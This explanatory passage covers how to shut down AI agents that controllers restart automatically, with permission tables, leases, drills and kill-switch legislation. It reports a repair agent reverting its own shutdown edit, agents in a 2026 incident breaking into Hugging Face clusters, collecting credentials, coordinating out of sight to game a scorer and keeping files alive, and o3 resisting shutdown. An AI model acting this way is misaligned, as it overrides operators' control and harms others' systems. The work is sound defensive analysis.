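Taking the agent off the list removes the 168 hours but leaves the other 10. Those 10 hours illustrate Omohundro's argument on a small scale. The agent's job goes slightly worse while it is off, which gives it a reason to stay on even if nobody asked it to protect itself. If the company also has a second repair agent ready to take over, the 10 hours disappear too. If the agent understood all this and still reverted the edit, its task would not explain why.

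The result also depends on what the agent may do:

| The agent's permission | What happens after the engineer's edit |
|---|---|
| Read records and send alerts | It reports an outage and shuts down |
| Delete Pods so that controllers replace them | It shuts down, because deleting Pods can't raise the number of copies |
| Change Deployments in the cluster | It raises its number to one, and Argo CD sets it back to zero about five seconds later |
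| Propose changes to Git | It proposes restoring its entry, and an engineer can refuse |
| Commit changes to Git | It reverts the edit and keeps running |

An agent with permission to change every record in the cluster would be riskier than the third row suggests, because Argo CD keeps its own settings in the cluster and the agent could switch off automated sync.

The company could instead change the instruction to "keep available whatever the approved file specifies". After the engineer's edit, the file specifies zero copies of the agent, so an agent that follows the instruction shuts down in all five cases, treating the target as the ReplicaSet controller does. This works only if someone other than the agent controls the file, since an agent that can approve its own edits can also change what its task requires.

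Permissions are a more reliable safeguard than wording, because small changes in wording had large effects in the shutdown experiments. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that even a convincing instruction to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools. An agent without permission to commit to Git can't revert the edit, however it interprets its task, unless it finds a way around the restriction.

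### Four combinations

Infrastructure persistence and shutdown resistance can occur separately or together:

| Infrastructure persistence | Shutdown resistance | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | A model that an engineer starts by hand to summarise one document | Stop the process |
| Present | Absent | The chatbot | Change the highest record |
| Absent | Present | o3 in the maths test | Stop it with a control that it can't reach, then examine its task and instructions |
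| Present | Present | The repair agent with permission to commit to Git | Remove its permission, then change the highest record and look for other changes it made |

An operator can distinguish the chatbot from the repair agent by checking the history of the records, but not just by seeing a service come back. When controllers replace one of the chatbot's Pods, the spec stays the same, whereas the repair agent keeps running because its own account has changed the file.

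If an engineer edits the file before removing the repair agent's permission to change it, the agent, which reacts faster than she does, may undo her edit before she can remove the permission.

A system can also move from one combination to another. For example, a model with shutdown resistance but no controller would gain infrastructure persistence by creating a Deployment for itself, which takes a single request.

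### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized control of Kubernetes clusters while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some may have been impossible. The agents found ways to reach one another and the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to get information that might help them pass.

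By 12 July, the agents had administrator-level access to view one Hugging Face cluster and had created Pods in two others. On 19 July, agents in another test gained full control of a cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI describes agents using this access to read private data, collect credentials and reach further machines.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate, and the rest ran GPT-5.6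 Sol.

The agents persisted mainly in trying to solve their tasks. OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up, and that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

The activity also outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed work by hundreds of others. Some agents began to build what was in effect a small reconciliation loop. Wijk and colleagues describe how these agents placed an altered file in shared storage, ran scripts to check that it was still there and unchanged, and asked other agents to do the same so that the file would survive if the original agents crashed or finished.

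Old records and training also helped the activity continue. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, but agents built new ones two days later. The research model had trained at a time when such boards existed. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access.

The incident also shows a weakness in human approval. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics". In what appears to be the same case, OpenAI found that nobody accepted the change, but proposing it was enough to make the repository's automated tests run the agent's code. A company that lets a repair agent propose changes to Git therefore also has to control what runs before anyone approves them.

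### Whether survival played a part

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. An agent could cite several reasons. Information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work, was cited by 97 agents, finding solutions by 89, and helping other agents by 21. None of the seven labels the model used was for staying in operation.

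The scorer was the main reason about 60 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, and solutions or other agents' transcripts were the main reason for about 30. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents attacked to pass their test.

Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs. One went ahead after another agent made its approval conditional on accepting "permadeath". A different agent first tried to delay, writing that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, then decided to go ahead for the benefit of the others. Its reluctance may have reflected a wish to pass rather than a wish to continue, because losing its remaining budget would also have ended its chance of passing.

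Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, because they had seen an answer by a route the scorer would reject. An agent that cared only about its score therefore had little to lose by volunteering, but one that valued continuing for its own sake would still have had a reason to refuse. The sacrifices are therefore better evidence that the agents lacked a strong wish to survive than that they were generous.

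In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Anthropic researcher Andrew Hall called such behaviour "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. An agent could also treat its own run as expendable while wanting the group to continue. But the group's large projects were ways to deceive the scorer, so the goal of passing the test explains them without assuming a collective wish to survive.

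The evidence about motives has serious limits. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and the model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Wijk called the model's analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which also reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal everything that influences it.

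METR has called for independent investigations into what "motives" drive such incidents and how training produces them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The July investigation didn't cover training, which OpenAI reviewed separately. In some training tasks, OpenAI had rewarded agents that got results by breaking into off-limits parts of their environment, and this behaviour became more common as training went on. This could plausibly explain the attack without a survival motive.

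OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July. It then found one more version, which had received little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. The delay looks like the forgotten-server problem, in which the owner's list of running programs is incomplete.

### Copying a model beyond the cluster

An operator can remove a hosted model by changing the highest record only if every copy of the model depends on records the operator controls. If the model copied its weights to someone else's machines, changing that record would not remove those copies.

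Evaluators usually study the necessary skills separately. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares the schemes that METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. The main parts of these schemes are acquiring resources, getting a copy of the model out, adapting to a new environment, and self-improvement.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured some of these skills in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but their results on the others were more varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces these results. Both models are now well behind the best available.

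A model can score well on each skill that replication requires and still often fail at the whole task. If replication takes five steps in a row and a model has a 90% chance of completing each, it completes all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If its chance on one of the steps is only 10%, its overall chance falls to about 7%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that using several such skills together over long periods in the real world was "beyond current systems".

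The July incident weakens that conclusion. Agents combined several of the skills over a number of days on real companies' systems, including finding credentials and using other people's computers. They could also share successes, which the calculation above ignores. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1% chance of solving a step, the chance that at least one would solve it and tell the rest is

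1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

Copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 1%. Even so, creating a Pod in another company's cluster is much easier than moving a large model's weights there and keeping the copy running unnoticed. The incident is evidence about the component skills and coordination, but only indirect evidence about full replication.

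Some earlier laboratory results are weaker evidence of motive than they sound. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes a model that avoided shutdown by copying itself. The researchers, acting as a malicious outsider, had added code that ordered the model to replicate first when someone tried to stop the system. Because the model was following an order, the test measured its ability to copy itself, not whether it would choose to.

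### The "Artificial Id" experiments

If a model had copies in many places, stopping one would leave the others running. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a September preprint by an independent researcher, lists this among the risks of agents that carry their state from one task to the next. The paper proposes giving agents an internal drive that influences whether they continue, stop or change what they are doing. A separate reasoning model would work out how to do it.

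Shkolnikov tested a small part of the idea in a simulated dish, where a controller influences how a simple body moves. In the tests that involve sensing, the controller has only 20 parameters. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expires, a slightly altered copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller takes over the same body. The controllers receive no instruction to seek food and no information about how long they have left, but those that keep the body near food last longer and leave more copies.

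In the first test, the population settled on a constant backward push, which kept the body near food without sensing it. Shkolnikov had expected the population to learn to steer. In the second test, he made a constant push insufficient, and controllers that used the food signal became dominant. They kept the body near food 68% to 86% of the time in three runs, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push.

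He then swapped left and right in the signal. Populations that could no longer change fell below 1%, while those that could still change recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs. By Kenton and colleagues' test, unlike a fixed controller, the changing population adapts to new consequences.

In this small working example, selection favoured behaviour that prolonged a controller's run, although nobody gave the controllers survival as a goal. The example provides little evidence about shutdown. Shkolnikov writes that the experiments "do not demonstrate shutdown avoidance", and he marks incomplete shutdown through copying as "Not tested". He also notes that the results don't establish self-preservation by an individual controller, and that he never connected the drive to a reasoning model or to outside tools.

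If someone builds the full system, Shkolnikov wants permissions to stay outside the drive, so it can't extend its own authority, issue itself credentials or erase the record of its actions.

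## How to stop an AI service that is restarted automatically

Suppose the company's chatbot has become an agent that pays refunds. It still runs as three copies in a Deployment, and Argo CD still matches the cluster to a file in Git. The agent has a key to the payment system, and a nightly job makes it work through unanswered complaints. The company decides to retire it. Nothing is going wrong, so an engineer can take the steps in the order that causes the least trouble:

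1. She sets the number of copies to zero in the highest record, which here is the Git file. If she started lower down, the controllers would undo her work. Setting the number to zero is safer than deleting the entry, because automated sync applies a changed number even when pruning is off, and she can reverse it with one edit.
2. She blocks new starts from other sources. She suspends the nightly job and switches off any autoscaler that can start a service from zero when a request arrives. She can also have the API server refuse every new Pod that uses the agent's image, in case she has forgotten a record somewhere. The kubelet can still restart containers in Pods that already exist, so this rule doesn't replace the next step.
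3. She checks that the running copies have ended. The controllers normally terminate them within a few minutes of her edit. If a node has lost contact with the control plane, she has to reach the machine some other way or cut its power, because deleting the Pod's record wouldn't stop the program.
4. She revokes the agent's credentials, closes its network routes and, if another company hosts the model, ends its access to that too. Waiting until the copies have ended lets them save their logs and finish payments they have begun. A key keeps working for any program that has a copy of it, including a script the agent started on another machine, so she can't skip this step.
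5. She cancels the work still waiting in queues and in the workflow engine. The copies could add tasks for as long as they ran, so clearing the queue earlier might have missed some. If she left a refund waiting for a customer's receipt, another program connected to the engine could pay it weeks later. A person has to take over the unfinished cases.
6. She watches to make sure that nothing comes back.

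The last step takes longer than it might seem, because the slowest route back sets the length of the wait:

| How the agent could return | Longest wait before it does |
|---|---|
| A controller replaces a Pod | Seconds, plus two minutes to load the model |
| Argo CD applies the Git file | About three minutes |
| The kubelet restarts a crashing container | Five minutes |
| The nightly job runs | 24 hours |
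| A customer answers an old message | Days or weeks |
| A disconnected node rejoins the cluster | No limit |

An engineer who watches for an hour would catch only the first three. She can shorten the wait by triggering some of the other events, such as by starting the nightly job by hand and answering a test customer's message. Waiting does not help with a disconnected node, so she has to account for every machine that ran a copy. She should also look for running processes and for activity under the agent's accounts, since the cluster's records can be wrong about both.

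### Pulling the plug

The order changes if the agent is doing harm. Suppose it starts paying two wrong refunds a minute. Argo CD may take three minutes to detect the edit in Git, and the copies then have up to 30 seconds to exit, so the agent could pay seven more refunds. Blocking its connection to the payment system stops the refunds at once, so the engineer should do that first. She should then go through the other steps, because otherwise the controllers will keep three copies running and trying to reconnect. Similarly, if an agent can edit the Git file, she has to remove that permission before she changes the file.

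The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice. It published interim guidance on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC warns that this may take more than stopping the AI process, and suggests controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the agent's connection to its model.

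Much of the other advice makes such a stop easier. Each agent should have its own identity, so that an operator can revoke its access without locking out people or other programs. A proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests, can add the credentials so that the agent never holds a key it could copy. The NCSC also recommends naming the people responsible for an agent's activity. It suggests running early experiments during office hours, when someone is there to intervene, before running them on nights and weekends.

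The agency advises against relying on instructions alone. One reason is that an agent on a long task may compress its record of the conversation and lose an important restriction. A blocked network route still works if that happens.

### Stand-down drills

An organisation can test these measures by practising them. Homeland Security News Wire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it can no longer access any system and is no longer doing anything. Both checks are necessary because an idle agent may still have a working key, and an agent that has lost one account may keep working through another. The agent's reply is poor evidence that it has stopped, since models in the *ShutdownMod* tests sometimes agreed to stop while choosing the action to postpone stopping.

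Under the proposal, agents would get no access to systems until the organisation is sure they will stop. Taken literally, this is circular, because a drill can't show that an agent loses its access unless it already has some. An organisation could avoid this by running the first drills on copies of its systems, with accounts that can't do any damage.

Agents that work as a team have to take the drill as a team. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each agent has a 0.3% chance of ignoring an order to stop, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 agents ignores it is

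1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

Agents can also affect one another in ways that testing each agent alone can't detect. One agent might hold a task and pass it to another after the stop, or restore a file that a third was using.

A model may recognise a drill as a test, so the organisation should cut the agent's access by force as well as ask it to stop.

### Leases

Every step so far depends on an order reaching a machine. Operators can instead let the agent run only while it has current permission. Some trains work this way and stop if the driver releases a pedal.

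Engineers call permission of this kind a lease. A renewal service extends the lease at short intervals as long as the company approves of the agent. If the lease runs out, a small program on the node kills the agent's process. The agent must not be able to change this program, the node's clock or its own lease. The kubelet will restart the process as usual, so the new process has to wait for a valid lease before it does any work.

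Kubernetes uses leases only to detect nodes that have stopped reporting, and the programs on those nodes keep running. A lease stops a program only if something running alongside it enforces the lease.

Let *L* be the length of the lease, and suppose renewals are so frequent that a healthy agent always has almost *L* left. If the company withdraws its approval but the node never gets the order, the agent still stops within *L*. The cost appears when the renewal service breaks down. An outage of length *D* does no harm if *D* is shorter than *L*. If it is longer, a healthy agent goes down for

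*D* − *L* + 2 minutes,

where the two minutes are for loading the model.

To see the trade-off, suppose the renewal service has twenty outages of 5 minutes in a year, three of 45 minutes and one of six hours. Suppose a faulty agent pays two wrong £40 refunds a minute, a stop order gets lost once in ten years, and each minute without the agent costs £5. The expected yearly cost is then a tenth of the loss from one lost order, plus the cost of the agent's downtime.

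| Lease length | Wrong refunds after a lost stop order | Interruptions to a healthy agent per year | Downtime per year | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | 24 | 10 h 19 min | £3,103 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 4 | 7 h 43 min | £2,395 |
| 1 hour | 120 | 1 | 5 h 2 min | £1,990 |
| 1 day | 2,880 | 0 | None | £11,520 |

Of these four leases, the one-hour lease is cheapest. If the wrong refunds were £400 each, the ten-minute lease would be cheapest, at £3,115. The calculation assumes that harm grows steadily with time, which is reasonable for small refunds but not for an agent that could do something irreversible in its first minute, because even the shortest lease would expire too late to prevent it.

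Running three copies of the agent doesn't help in these outages, since all three depend on the same renewal service and stop together. The company could run several renewal servers, but if any one of them can extend the lease, withdrawing approval requires reaching all of them. This brings back some of the risk the lease was meant to remove.

### Deadlines and expiry dates

A deadline is simpler because nobody has to renew it. An operator can give a Kubernetes Job a maximum running time, after which the cluster terminates the Job's Pods and doesn't retry. This suits a task with a clear end, such as summarising one night's complaints. The limit applies only to that Job, so a nightly schedule will still start a new one the next night.

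An expiry date generally works only on the highest record, because the controllers would replace anything below it that expired. The company could put the date in the Git file and have a program set the number of copies to zero once the date passes, unless someone extends it. Forgotten services would then stop, because nobody would extend their dates.

Who renews the lease matters as much as how often it is renewed. If a program renews it whenever the Git file specifies three copies, the lease protects against lost shutdown orders but not against neglect. Requiring a person to confirm every three months that the agent is still useful reduces that risk, at least until the person confirms out of habit.

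Credentials can expire too, and the NCSC recommends giving them the shortest lifetime that works. If the payment key lasts an hour, a copy the engineer overlooks in the fourth step is useless within an hour, provided that nothing still running can obtain a new key.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Some American politicians want the law to require that powerful AI systems can be stopped. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a new model until it had been on sale for some time, although the Department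 of Homeland Security could change the definitions by rule.

Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (the computing of replies), end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Ending users' access wouldn't stop the refund agent's nightly job, because no user starts it, and stopping inference wouldn't stop a script that the agent had already launched. The bill doesn't define "shut down" or mention restarts. The department would have to issue binding rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and voluntary standards for shutting systems down within 180 days, so companies might have to obey the rules three months before seeing the standards.

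If the Secretary of Homeland Security decided that a "covered incident" had occurred, they could order the company to take any of the four actions, in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order itself. The government would have no shutdown control of its own and no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

After an order, the company would also have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic logs of what it did. Investigators need this evidence, and the company needs the weights if the order turns out to be a mistake. But the company then still has everything needed to restart the model, so the shutdown lasts only if no surviving record specifies the model. Preservation also rules out some quick ways of stopping an agent. For example, deleting a Sandbox also deletes the agent's disk,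 so an engineer who might need the agent's notes should suspend the Sandbox instead, or copy the disk first.

### Whether an automatic restart is "interference"

Covered incidents include "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a covered system. Suppose an authorized engineer deletes the agent's Deployment to shut it down, and Argo CD restores it five seconds later. If that counts as interference, the company would have 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, and the incident could lead to an emergency order.

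The interference clause doesn't specify who or what has to interfere, and it doesn't require a motive. The concealment clause, by contrast, applies only to concealment "by such technology". A court could infer that interference by something other than the technology, such as a deployment tool, is enough.

The opposing argument starts with the neighbouring word, "sabotage", which suggests a deliberate act. Lawyers often interpret a vague word in light of the one beside it. Argo CD was also following a lawful instruction, since the company's own file still specified three copies. On this view, the engineer gave an incomplete order and nothing interfered with it. The broadest reading would also be unworkable, because clusters replace Pods all day and the department doesn't need a report about each replacement.

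It would be sensible to judge a restart by whether the operator had changed the highest record. If she had, and something changed it back, "interference" is a natural description whatever the cause. If she had only deleted something below that record, she had not finished the shutdown.

"Loss of control", another kind of covered incident, is much narrower. It requires the system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill lists subverting a shutdown mechanism as an example, but the unintended goal is part of the definition. The two clauses therefore treat the same event differently:

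| Event | Interference with a shutdown instruction? | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Argo CD restores an agent that an engineer tried to shut down | Arguable | No, because the agent pursued no unintended goal |
| A repair agent reverts the edit that would switch it off | Probably | Unclear, because the company told it to keep every service running |
| A deployed model disables a shutdown script to finish its task | Yes | Only if its goal counts as unintended |
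| o3 interferes in Palisade's maths test | No, because the bill excludes structured testing | No, for the same reason |

Leaving motive out of the interference clause is an advantage. After more than a year of experiments, researchers still disagree about why o3 interfered with its shutdown, and a regulator in an emergency would have far less time. The company's engineers would still need to know the cause, because an edit in Git fixes the first case but not the third.

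Another clause could soften the penalties. A company that violated an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, but a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If Argo CD brought a model back after the government had ordered it off, the company might call that a defect and avoid up to $600 million in fines. The department could reply that it isn't a defect, because someone chose the setting that restarted the model.

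### Where the proposals stand

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office names the attack on Hugging Face as one of two incidents whose problems the bill addresses. But as Broadband Breakfast points out, a covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, and the attack began inside a test with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The sponsors could answer that the agents left the test when they reached another company's systems. The bill's definition of red-teaming, one form of structured testing, helps that answer because it specifies a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define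 "other structured testing".

On 16 September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would also require a kill switch. The companies would decide whether to use the switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Fast-tracking needs the consent of every senator, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected.

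California has moved further, though it has no binding rule yet. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut down their models completely. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that he ordered a study of the idea in September 2026, without requiring companies to do anything immediately. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down,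 which comes close to requiring a stand-down drill.

California could act earlier than the federal government could under Lieu's bill, which allows an order only after a covered incident has occurred. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The plan requires legislation. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted it and that Newsom wants it passed before he leaves office.

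Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. A button that only kills the process would be unlikely to meet this requirement if the cluster starts a new one within seconds.

### What critics say about kill switches

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that a government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a threat such as a cyberattack. He also warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. The article reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The dates don't fit that explanation very well, since the text Lieu posted is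 dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The incident did help the bill get attention, though.

Thierer's point about speed is stronger, and it applies to companies as well. A faulty agent keeps doing harm until people notice the problem, decide what to do, and the stop takes effect. A ten-minute lease shortens only the last step, so it makes almost no difference if nobody notices the problem for a week. Lieu's bill would require companies to report incidents they know about but not to look for them, and agents that hide from monitoring are the hardest to notice. The NCSC's guidance goes further. It recommends monitoring agents in near real time and labelling their outgoing messages, so that an outsider under attack can tell whose agent it is and ask the owner to stop it.

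Someone also needs the authority to decide when to stop a service. Kennedy would leave that decision to the companies, which know their systems best but lose money by stopping them. Lieu and Newsom want the government to be able to overrule a company. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department has already had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because it had no better law. A government can also make mistakes. Under Lieu's bill, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a mistaken shutdown could cost it $7 million over those five days.

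Other people may depend on the system that is being shut down. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That objection is fair against a broad mandate but weaker against Lieu's bill, which has high thresholds. The bill would also have the department consider partial measures, the risk to critical infrastructure, and a switch to a backup or an earlier version. AWS similarly recommends that its customers have an emergency process for returning agents to a stable version or a safe mode. The backup has to differ from the original in whatever made it dangerous, because a cluster that automatically replaces a faulty model with another copy of the same model has only restarted it.

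Copies on other people's machines are the hardest to stop. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in the Arizona Daily Star article *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping an AI in one building could be "trivially easy", for instance by cutting the power. But Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that an agent doesn't need any particular model. The software connecting a model to its tools, called the harness, may be only 20 to 30 lines long and can run almost anywhere. An agent that loses access to OpenAI's models can switch to one from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer. Nguyen concludes that the only sure way to stop such an agent is to shut down the whole internet.

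He is right that shutting down one model doesn't necessarily stop the agent, just as a Deployment can survive a change of model. But the harness still needs a computer to run on and a model that responds to its requests. Commercial providers can close the accounts it uses, although each provider would have to do this separately. Suspending an account is one of the four abilities in Lieu's bill. The new model may also behave differently from the old one, since models differed widely in the shutdown experiments.

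Closing accounts doesn't stop an agent if its harness uses published weights on private hardware, because the agent doesn't need a provider to run its model. Stopping that agent requires finding the machine and persuading or forcing its owner to turn it off.
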